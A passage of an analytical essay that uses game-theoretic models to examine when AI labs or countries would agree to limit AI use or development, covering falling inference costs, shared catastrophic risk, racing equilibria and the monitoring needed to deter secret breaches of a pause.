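Cheating is very tempting in a Tullock contest, since a lab that makes even a tiny effort against a rival making none takes the whole prize. The temptation is therefore close to 50. But because the gain is 25, the weight that a lab must put on the next period is 50/75, or about 0.67, however cheap use becomes. (That a trivial effort could win everything is the least realistic part of the model, and it probably overstates the temptation.)

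Unlimited use also makes the stronger lab more willing to agree. Suppose B pays k times as much per unit as A does, perhaps because A has better chips. A's condition is still V·y/(x + y)² = c, and B's is V·x/(x + y)² = kc. Dividing the second by the first gives x/y = k, so A wins a share k/(1 + k) of the prize. Both labs spend the same amount, kV/(1 + k)². What A has left is

V·k/(1 + k) − V·k/(1 + k)² = V·(k/(1 + k))²

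A prefers an equal split, worth V/2, as long as (k/(1 + k))² is less than one half, which means k must be below 1 + √2, or about 2.4. With V = 100, A gets 44 from the contest if its costs are half of B's, so it prefers the 50 from an equal split. If its costs are a third of B's, it gets 56 from the contest and refuses to split. When k is about 2.4, A would take 71 percent of the prize in the contest, so it gives up 21 percentage points of the prize by agreeing to split equally, whereas in the earlier model with c = 1 it would not give up even 2 points.

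Even here, an agreement between two labs can bring in a third. According to *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026), a competitor in a three-way contest stays out if its ratio of unit cost to the value it places on the prize exceeds the sum of the other two's ratios. If labs A and B have equal ratios, a third lab whose ratio is more than twice theirs does best to stay out while they compete. If A and B agree to stop, the third lab faces no opposition and enters.

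### When use has a ceiling

The two models give opposite results because the first caps use. Suppose a lab in a Tullock contest has a use for at most M units, each costing c. When both labs use M units, the last unit is worth about V/(4M) to each. If c is below that, both labs use all M units and each spends cM. The gain from restriction is V/4 or cM, whichever is smaller. With M = 10 and V = 100, the gain varies with c as follows.

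| Unit cost c | Units each lab uses | Gain from restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 | 10 (the ceiling) | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 (the ceiling) | 1 |

At first, falling costs only raise the volume. Once the labs reach the ceiling, every further fall reduces the gain in proportion.

In practice, the effect of extra use more often tapers off than stops. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* models this case by setting the effect of x units of use equal to x^(1/γ). The share of the prize that competitors waste then falls to (1/γ)(N − 1)/N, so each of two labs spends V/(4γ). If it takes four times as much use to double the effect (γ = 2), each lab spends 12.5. If four times as much use adds only 6 percent to the effect (γ = 25), each spends 1, and the labs gain as little from an agreement as they did in the model with c = 1.

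Low use costs therefore hinder agreements about uses that have an upper limit or whose benefits soon level off, but they do not reduce the gain from limiting a use that labs can keep benefiting from as they scale it up.

### Which case fits AI

Some uses of AI quickly reach a point where more spending achieves nothing. Suppose lab B has 2,000 engineers, and lab A can have an AI model research each of them and write a personal job offer for $5 per engineer. Lab A can contact all of them for $10,000. If B does the same to an equally large A, the two labs have wasted $20,000 between them. Both might like a rule against such campaigns, but negotiating it would cost more than it saved.

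AI research looks much more like the Tullock case. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better on many tasks the more one spends on running them, according to the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. It is less clear how long this continues. METR (2026) describes a common practice of reporting a model's score at the point where extra spending stops helping, and adds that such a score is not well defined if extra spending never stops helping. Gundlach and colleagues assume that scores rise with the logarithm of computing power until they near the top of the scale, so each doubling of computing power brings a similar gain but costs twice as much as the one before.

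Research as a whole probably has diminishing returns without a nearby ceiling. In Gan's model, a lab with four times the research compute advances twice as fast at any given level of capability. If a lab's share of the prize depended directly on that pace, γ would be 2, and a joint limit would still save each lab an eighth of the prize. Gan assumes this relationship between compute and pace and does not measure it, so an eighth is only a rough guide.

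Anthropic's behaviour gives some evidence that research has not saturated. The company says in its registration statement that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity, and Gan infers that it turns away paying customers to keep chips in research. If research had saturated, Anthropic would do better to sell those chip hours.

However, a narrow agreement captures little of the Tullock gain. During a sixty-day wait, researchers would keep running the old model on the same chips, so the labs would spend nearly as much on the race and get slightly less for it. To save the 25, an agreement has to limit total effort, for example by capping the share of compute that each lab may put into capability research. Otherwise the labs will move their spending from the restricted use to the next best one.

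### Cost per token, per task and per frontier run

Whether use costs are falling depends on what one counts. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 percent interval of about 10 to 59 percent. Zhu matched more than 21,000 posted prices to a capability scale built from test scores. Most of the fall came in months when new models were released at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. The price did not fall from January to July 2026.

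A cheaper token does not guarantee a cheaper answer, because newer models often use more tokens. Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and David Roodman therefore find the cheapest model that reaches a given score and count all the tokens it uses, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains. On five tests of mathematics, science and games, they found that the cost of a fixed score fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 reached one score on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004. Gundlach and colleagues, who also count tokens, found that costs fell 5- to 10-fold a year for the models that offered the best value.

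Zhu's estimate is so much lower partly because it covers models across the market, while the other two track the cheapest way to reach a given score. Few customers switch models often enough to get those savings, but a lab can usually choose the cheapest of its own models for a job, so the two higher estimates are probably a better guide to a lab's use cost. Zhu's data can't establish whether the cost per completed task rose or fell, because Zhu applied token counts from July or August 2026 to earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn the result reported in an earlier version of the paper.

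The cost of running the best available model has gone up. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it rose 3- to 18-fold a year on the benchmarks they studied, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues point out that if prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the better score costs ten times as much as the old one.

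Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues on its blog that the cost per task has risen because models now complete longer tasks. On tasks so long that a frontier model succeeds only half the time, the model costs roughly 3 percent of what a person would, and this percentage has not increased as models have improved. A use can therefore become more expensive for a lab and still cost much less than the staff time it replaces.

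For an agreement, the distinction between a fixed capability and the frontier matters. Suppose labs A and B promise not to use models above a certain level for some task with a ceiling, and that this use has a cost c of 10 when they sign. If costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, c will be between 1 and 2 a year later, and an agreement that was easily worth a K of 5 no longer is. The fall may be fastest just after signing. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that Emberson and Roodman found costs dropped by 66 percent a quarter when models had just reached a level, and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. The fall is not always smooth, though. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, barely moved between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped steeply in the middle of the year.

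An agreement that follows the frontier, such as a wait after each new model, does not weaken in this way, because each new model has a new and probably higher use cost.

### Compute taken from customers

All of these figures are prices that customers pay, and a lab's own costs may move differently. Emberson and Roodman offer one explanation for the early drop: a company with a new capability can charge a premium until competitors catch up. That premium doesn't change how many chips the lab needs to run its model. But if the lab uses chip time it could have sold at the higher price, it gives up the premium, so its use cost is highest when the model is new.

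Much of Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute spending does not go toward serving paying customers. Gan calculates from Anthropic's registration statement that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Gan also cites estimates that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025.

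Not all of this counts as use cost, since it includes training new models, some safety work and the free service. Even so, the figures make it hard to describe AI research as a cheap use. The cost of an hour of computation may have fallen, but the labs have responded by buying far more hours. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year. One would expect total spending to rise as unit costs fall in a Tullock contest over a growing prize, but also at a company whose customers keep multiplying. The small share of spending that goes to serving paying customers suggests that the contest is a large part of the explanation.

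The use cost is low only when the lab has no better use for its compute or the task is small. Making a few thousand job offers is a small task, as are many other narrow uses of AI against a rival. A separate agreement is least likely to be worthwhile for these narrow uses.

### Limiting development instead

If use costs are too low to make restricting use worthwhile, labs may do better to restrict development. Suppose that A and B have not yet built the capability, and that building it would cost each of them 10, on top of a use cost of 1. An agreement not to build it then saves each lab 11. The temptation to cheat falls from 19 to 9, because a lab that cheats must first bear the development cost. The tolerated mismatch rises back to 11 percentage points, and the weight that a lab must put on the next period falls to 9/20, or 0.45. The agreement is slightly better on all these measures than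 the original one at c = 10.

The gap between training costs and use costs is also widening. Separate research by Epoch AI, cited in Hindustan Times, suggests that the cost of training frontier models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. So labs save more with each new generation if they agree before training starts, while they save less and less by not using a given model.

Large projects are also easier to observe. According to the research Gan summarises, chip monitoring can verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Distinguishing safety research from capability research, or one kind of internal use from another, is much harder. Outsiders also cannot copy a capability that nobody has built. These points probably help explain why Lifland and colleagues aim their pacing proposal at the creation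 of more capable models rather than at how labs use existing ones.

But a limit on development costs the labs more than a limit on use, because they lose the revenue from selling a new model. They could still sell the model if they had only promised not to use it for research. If those sales would have earned each lab more than 11, both refuse the limit on development. The labs could recover some of the lost revenue by using the idle chips to serve customers they now turn away. That may not always work, since Anthropic warns in its filing that if its needs change, it could be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly.

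The timing is also awkward. Labs save the development cost only if they agree before training, when they know least about what the model will be able to do and which lab will be ahead.

A ceiling on development also weakens with time. The cost of reaching the frontier is rising because the frontier keeps moving, but reproducing a fixed level of capability gets cheaper every year. If A and B stop at a certain level, a third company that cannot afford to pass it this year may be able to in two or three, so the ceiling has to cover more companies the longer it lasts.

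## When shared danger outweighs cheap use

In most of the examples so far, the shared harm h has been zero. Suppose now that each lab's use of its new models harms both labs by 5 points each, while the use cost stays at 1 (V = 100 and a = 0.2, as before). If both labs use their models, each gets 50 − 1 − 10 = 39. The gain from restriction, c + 2h, is now 11 instead of 1, slightly more than when the use cost was 10 and there was no shared harm. The temptation to cheat falls from 19 to 14, because a lab that cheats also harms itself.

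| Shared harm h (with c = 1) | Gain from restriction | Temptation to cheat | Weight a lab must put on the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 19 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 5 | 17 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 11 | 14 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 21 | 9 | 0.30 |
| 19 | 39 | 0 | 0 |

Low use costs therefore block an agreement only when the labs themselves bear little of the harm. For an agreement at h = 5, the labs need to expect only one or two more periods, compared with 19 at h = 0, and the stronger lab accepts a mismatch of up to 11 percentage points.

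In the last row, a lab no longer gains from using the model alone, and above that level of shared danger each lab would hold back without any agreement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes roughly this view of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. It argues that racing is against a racer's own interest once it counts the risk of catastrophe and the chance that its racing provokes its opponents to race.

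If labs can buy as much use as they like, low costs can even strengthen the case for an agreement. Take the Tullock contest again, and let every unit of use do 1 point of harm to both labs. A lab now stops buying when one more unit brings in c + 1, so each buys V/(4(c + 1)) units. For each of those units, a lab loses c in cost, 1 in harm from its own use and 1 from its rival's. The gain from stopping is

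(V/4) × (c + 2)/(c + 1)

This is 27 at c = 10, 37.5 at c = 1, and close to 50 when use is almost free. Lower costs lead to more use, which does more harm.

### Whose harm counts

The quantity h includes only the labs' own losses. In the two-lab model, if a disaster destroyed both companies, each would lose the 50 points it expects to earn. For h to be 5, each lab's use must raise the chance of that disaster by 10 percentage points. If it raises the chance by only 1 percentage point, h is 0.5, the gain from restriction is 2, and the required weight on the next period goes back up to 0.90.

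A risk of that size can be minor for a company and enormous for the public. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, or $30 trillion for a country of 300 million people. A company worth $1 trillion that faces a 1 percent chance of ruin has an expected loss of $10 billion, one three-thousandth as much. That financial loss to shareholders doesn't include the risk to the lives of the people who run the labs, which they may weigh heavily.

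Likewise, public worry affects the labs' incentives only if people stop buying from them, sue them or vote for rules that restrict them. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly.

These three responses affect an agreement differently. If an accident at one lab brings new rules for the whole industry, both labs lose, so the loss belongs in h. If a court makes the responsible lab pay, only that lab loses, so liability works like a higher use cost. Expected damages of 5 would raise both c and the gain from 1 to 6. The temptation would fall to 14, the same as with a shared harm of 5, but the required weight would be 0.70 with damages and 0.56 with shared harm.

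Losing customers can help even less, because those who leave the lab that had the accident may go to its rival. Suppose each use moves 5 points to the rival this way. The temptation is again 14, but when both labs use their models the transfers cancel, and the gain from restriction is still only 1. Customers' reactions add to that gain only if an accident puts them off AI in general.

### Early models of a shared disaster

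*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a shared danger affects a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster worth 0 to every team.

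A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, so it takes no risks. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If skills range from 0 to m and nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of

m/(en)

for n teams, or full safety if that figure is above 1. With m = 1, two teams at maximum enmity each choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity falls by half, both choose full safety. Five teams at maximum enmity choose 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster.

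So the risk of a shared disaster restrains a team only to the extent that the team prefers a rival's success to the disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models an extreme version of the hostile case. Two players can each deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes nearly everything. If the system is unsafe, it ruins both. Because the ruin is equally bad for the leader and the follower, it doesn't affect a player's choice between leading and following.

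Suppose deployment costs 10, the AGI is safe with probability one half, and the follower gets nothing. Leading beats following whenever the prize is worth more than 20, however bad the disaster would be. But if each player would lose 100 in a disaster, deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region", where both players rush to deploy even though each expects deployment to make it worse off. A worse disaster widens this region without slowing either player down.

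The cancellation depends on the rival deploying anyway, so that waiting doesn't reduce the danger. In the two-lab model, waiting does reduce it, because each lab's use adds its own harm. To get closer to Tan's case, suppose the harm comes all at once with the first use, and each lab loses 25. If A expects B to use its model, A uses its own too, since that protects 20 of the prize at a cost of 1. If A expects B to wait, A also waits, because using its model would gain it 20 but lose it 26 (25 from the harm and 1 from the cost of use). Both using and both waiting are therefore stable, as in a stag hunt, but each lab is 26 points better off if both wait.

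Tan's result therefore applies to labs that have no agreement, and it makes an agreement more valuable. Tan accepts part of this, citing a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players decide before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. But Tan argues that AI companies and states are already racing, so each has to assume its rival will accelerate. Whether an agreement could change that assumption depends mostly on what each side can observe.

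A large danger can also make a lab move faster if it trusts itself more than its rival. In Tan's example, a player believes its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. If it puts the probabilities at 60 and 50 percent, and a disaster would lose it 100 points, then being first is worth an extra 10 points for safety alone. Such a player could still prefer that nobody deploys.

Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region: liability for the player that deploys, and a rule that makes the winner share the prize. Although no court could collect damages after human extinction, Tan argues that liability still deters a developer, who cannot know beforehand whether a failure would be small enough for the courts to survive.

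### Pacing without any use cost

In the race that Fudenberg and Koh model, development has no direct cost, so only the shared danger can make a firm hold back. Each of the two firms chooses a speed between a full pause and an all-out race. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a steady rate g, a fraction of racing speed. The firms run no risk while both are at or below the threshold. When the more advanced firm passes it, both face a chance of disaster, which tends to grow with the distance past the threshold. The only loss the firms count from a disaster is their own future profits.

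If level firms at the threshold both slow to the pace of safety, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), as before, where α is the rate at which a firm's own racing raises its profits and β is the rate at which its rival's racing lowers them. A firm that slows alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps racing. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with an effective disaster rate, the constant rate that would harm a firm's prospects as much as the actual, growing risk of a race.

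| Effective disaster rate | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing. Permanent pacing from a level start is not an equilibrium. |
| Between the two amounts | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing. Racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium. |

These are equilibria in which firms react only to the current state of the race. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where the effective rate is 0.9 and one firm starts slightly ahead. If that firm slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then paces too, both are safe for good. But if the rival will race whatever happens, the leader races as well, because it gets 0.3448 by racing from the start and 0.3396 by slowing down first, a difference of less than 2 percent. Both payoffs are measured against its initial profits.

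In the middle range, an agreement mainly has to give each firm confidence that the other will pace. It needs no outside penalty, because a firm that races ahead loses the rival's restraint. The danger alone creates a gain from the agreement in this range, without relying on c. Above the upper cutoff, the firms have less need of an agreement, because a leader would benefit from slowing down briefly even against a rival that always races.

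Faster safety progress and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain, but neither guarantees it. When risk grows in proportion to the distance beyond the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can. An agreement is also easier to reach before the labs have gone far beyond what they can safely handle. Models already beyond the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, and if safety is very far behind, the leader would have to wait so long that it would prefer to keep racing.

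### Capabilities hidden until deployment

So far, each firm has been able to see how advanced the other is. Fudenberg and Koh then assume a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival doesn't know about it. A firm that secretly races throughout the delay builds a lead equal to the delay multiplied by 1 − g. If a firm that chooses safety advances at half the speed of one that races, and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of racing by the time the rival notices.

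The rival can respond by racing, but it can't recover those three months. In the middle range, pacing therefore survives only up to a certain delay, as long as the danger never becomes severe enough to restrain a firm on its own. Above the upper cutoff, the danger sustains pacing however long the delay, but pacing always fails below the lower cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each lab could shorten the delay by reporting progress before deployment.

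Armstrong and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about information. With two equally hostile teams and m = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to 67 percent when each team knows both teams' skills. A leader that sees a close rival behind it takes more risks to stay ahead. Their teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, so information only intensifies the competition, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to punish a breach. Openness between labs may therefore increase the danger unless it helps to enforce an agreement between them.

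### What racing labs demand for a month's delay

Gan quantifies the problem for three labs passing through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the stakes of all three. Slower development gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each new level of capability, but the labs also spend longer operating dangerous models. Gan measures the net effect of an extra month as a change in the cumulative hazard, the running total of risk.

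A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month cuts the hazard by enough. Under a common rule, the cut has to be at least r, the rate at which labs discount the future, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month. For a lab in a race, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, and π is the commercial prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The contest sensitivity κ measures how much each month of head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. With three labs, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

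The first term exceeds r because a lab bears only a third of the hazard it adds, so it demands three times the reduction. For the same reason, h appears once in a lab's decision to use its model and twice in the gain from an agreement. The second term reflects the fear of losing ground, since a lab lowers its odds of winning if it delays alone but not if all the labs delay together.

In Gan's main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent in the 18-month race and 6 percent under the common rule, which extends the takeoff to 69 months.

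The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from the behaviour of real labs, and Gan fitted κ to match. The slow outcome is also extreme, because the common rule allows just 0.06 percent of compute for capability research, which is nearly a ban. Gan's labs want such a long delay partly because their payoff leaves out revenue from customers along the way, so waiting lowers it only through discounting. If the rule may delay arrival by at most a year, the best outcome is a 30-month takeoff with a 47 percent probability of catastrophe. Real labs with investors to satisfy would be more likely to accept something like that.

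The results change when the assumed danger is lower. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at racing speed.

| | Assumed danger of 75% | Assumed danger of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability of catastrophe under a common rule** | 6% | 4% |
| **Hazard cut a racing lab demands for a month's delay** | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| **The same, as a multiple of the common rule's hurdle** | 33 | 6.9 |
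| **Share of the gap in risk due to the contest** | 65% | 44% |

The benefit of a common rule falls from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest explains less than half of the gap at the lower level, and the rest comes from labs ignoring the hazard they impose on each other. These shares are averages because they depend on which motive one removes first. In the 75 percent scenario, the contest accounts for 91 percent of the gap if removed first and 39 percent if removed second.

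### Acting alone, and publishing everything

A lab that takes the danger seriously might slow down without waiting for the others. In Gan's main scenario, if one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would bring. But rivals may speed up in response to a small cut if the commercial prize is small compared with what the labs have at stake anyway.

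For a similar reason, more spending on safety has a limited effect. If every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the racing labs would put all their remaining compute into capability research. The risk would fall only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

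Complete openness would slow Gan's labs to the pace they would keep under a common rule. It would end the contest between them, but that alone would still leave them doing more than five times as much research as under a common rule. They would slow further because, with every capability finding published immediately, each lab's work would advance a single shared frontier, and each lab would bear the full hazard that its work added.

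Publishing a month late would still give a lab a month's head start, and keeping research private would bring back the contest. Gan treats the result as a benchmark and does not claim that labs would stay open without enforcement. Requiring labs to disclose how much compute they use for safety would not have the same effect, because their findings would still be secret.

### More competitors, or richer ones

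In Gan's model, a race with more labs is harder to stop, because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the hazard it creates.

| Number of labs | Hurdle for a month's delay | Compute for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

This assumes that the industry's total risk at a given pace of research doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab instead adds its own risk, each lab may race less hard as the number of labs grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five labs.

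*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). The logic is the same as in Tan's suicide region, but here it applies only when many firms compete.

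More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk also depends on the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can reduce the risk of catastrophe, because firms that have something to gain from surviving spend part of them on safety. With more firms, extra resources increase the risk. Limiting access to computing power could therefore make catastrophe more likely in an industry with only a few labs.

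Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about acting alone. In their model, if one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly and investing in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A promise the firm can quietly abandon would not have this effect. Gan assumes that the lab keeps to its limit, and its rivals still slow down only partway, so credibility alone may not be enough.

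A joint limit can save each lab more in a crowded industry, but more labs have to sign it. Suppose that four equal labs use a capability with c = 1 and h = 5, and that their effects on market share cancel. Each loses 1 + 4 × 5 = 21, compared with 11 when there are two labs. If one of the four refuses to sign, the other three can still save 1 + 3 × 5 = 16 each by stopping, minus whatever they lose in market share to the fourth. The fourth lab benefits from their restraint without stopping itself, and would keep using the capability as long as that brings in more than 1 + 5 = 6.

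### If the danger is small

Many people in AI don't accept that the shared danger is nearly as large as these scenarios assume. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for a catastrophe. Those estimates are well below even the 25 percent case, though Gan's probability should be higher because it is conditional on a full-speed takeoff.

At those levels, part of Gan's explanation no longer holds. Below about 11.8 percent, labs would want to put more than half of their compute into research even without a contest, simply because they are impatient and ignore the harm they do to each other. A common rule would still help them a little. At an assumed danger of 5 percent, one more month of delay cuts a racing lab's cumulative hazard by 0.31 percent, slightly more than the 0.25 percent needed to make a joint delay worthwhile. An agreement with any appreciable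 cost would cancel much of that gain.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an agreement to pace would leave both firms worse off than racing if the effective disaster rate is below the lower cutoff. People who believe the rate is that low have good reason to suspect the motives of labs that ask for a joint limit. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbents and their profits.

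Labs may also disagree about the danger. Suppose A believes h is 5 and B believes it is 0. A then expects to gain 11 from an agreement, while B expects to gain 1. If the agreement costs each of them 3, B refuses, even if A is right. A could try to persuade B with test results, or cover enough of B's cost to make the agreement worthwhile for B. An accident might persuade B more quickly. Tan doubts that a disaster short of extinction would slow the race, since being first would be worth as much as before. Tan's reasoning holds if the labs treat the accident as a one-off. But if it leads them to expect more harm from each further use, h rises and they are less tempted to cheat.

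Another objection is that the danger is large but waiting doesn't reduce it. In Gan's model, slowing down works because safety research continues in the meantime. If that research taught the labs nothing, a slower takeoff would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would let them race. Similarly, the sixty-day wait helps only to the extent that testing reduces the harm, because the labs will use their new models once it ends. If each lab's use does 5 points of harm to both labs, and sixty days of testing would prevent a fifth of it, only 1 of those 5 points counts towards the agreement, and the gain from waiting is 3 instead of 11.

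## Detecting and deterring secret use

A lab that breaks a waiting period does so inside its own data centres, where its rival can't see. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) works out how much monitoring would deter a secret breach and whether the parties would pay for it. The parties are two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, considering a 36-month pause in AI development.

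Each country values survival at 1 and control of powerful AI at 4. If both pause or both advance, they share control equally. A catastrophe would destroy all of this value. Its probability is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff | Calculation |
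|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 2.5 | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 |
| **It advances in secret and the rival responds too late (a breakout)** | 3.2 | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 |
| **Both race** | 1.0 | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 |
| **It waits while the rival advances** | 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the gain from restriction is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Of that gain, 0.9 comes from lower risk and 0.6 from avoiding the cost of racing. The temptation to cheat is 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7.

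### Enough monitoring, at a price both will pay

In the model, monitoring detects a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month and reduces each country's payoff by 27m. The response window is the time in which detection is still useful. If detection comes within this window, the other country restarts its own programme and both receive the open-race payoff of 1.0. Otherwise, the cheating country keeps its payoff of 3.2.

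Let q be the chance of a finding within the window. Cheating doesn't pay if

3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q ≤ 2.5

so q must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. With T for the temptation and G for the gain, that is T/(T + G), the same fraction that decided how much weight two labs had to put on the next period.

The chance of a finding within t months is 1 − e^(−mt), where m is the monthly rate of findings. If the window is 12 months, a rate of 0.032 is enough, even though a finding would take 31 months on average. Achieving this rate lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still better than the 1.0 from racing.

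A shorter window requires a higher rate. But neither country will pay more than it gains, so 27m can't exceed 1.5, and m can't exceed 0.056. The two limits meet at a window of

(27/G) × ln((T + G)/G) = (27/1.5) × ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 6.89 months

Gan calls this the critical window. If the countries have less time than that, deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

Monitoring at the minimum rate removes the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheats anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 50 percent with a 12-month window would cost each country 1.56, slightly more than its entire gain.

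### Why the window shrinks

The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months of secret work to catch a leader that has stopped. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from learning the leader's methods, and it has fewer of them left to learn as it closes the gap.

This catch-up time falls during a pause. Both countries stop advancing, but their stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. A breach at the start of the pause takes 12 months to succeed, one after a year takes 8.6, and one after two years takes 5.7. At month 18.9 the catch-up time falls below the critical 6.89 months, and from then on the countries would no longer pay for enough monitoring, even though the visible gap between them is the same as on the first day.

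How long cooperation can last depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. Gan finds that it can last until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but can't begin if the cost doubles. If the wronged country needs one month to restart after detecting a violation, cooperation can last only until month 14.8 instead of 18.9, and if it needs two months, until month 10.9. Agreeing to do equal amounts of safety research, and verifying it, would make the pause safer and extend cooperation to month 25.5. A limit on new chips would also help, because the window for cooperation shrinks only while computing power grows.

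### If racing is cheap

The cost of racing in this model covers a country's whole development programme. For two labs that already have their new AI models, the equivalent is the use cost. The figures below come from putting lower racing costs into Gan's formulas and leaving everything else unchanged; they are not Gan's own figures.

| Cost of racing | Gain from restriction | Temptation to cheat | Chance of a timely finding needed | Critical window |
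|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 32% | 6.9 months |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 41% | 10.9 months |
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 50% | 17.0 months |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 59% | 26.8 months |

As in the two-lab model, a lower cost shrinks the gain and raises the temptation to cheat, so the countries need a better chance of catching a cheat but have less to spend on detection. In the last row, the model's limiting case, racing costs no more than pausing, so only the 0.9 gain from lower risk is left. The gain has fallen by 40 percent, but the critical window has almost quadrupled to 26.8 months.

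A secret advance succeeds within 12 months, and enough monitoring to cover that window would cost each country 2.0 to protect a gain of 0.9, so no agreement can start. An agreement could start only if the cost of racing were at least about 0.56, and at 0.6 it would fail before the fourth month. A lower monitoring cost could make up for a low cost of racing, but in the last row it would have to fall from 27 to about 12 just for the pause to begin.

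A higher risk of catastrophe helps, though less than one might expect. If racing has a cost of 0.2 but a race carries a 60 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 40, the gain is 1.5 again. But the critical window is still 11.2 months instead of 6.9, because the lower cost applies to cheating too.

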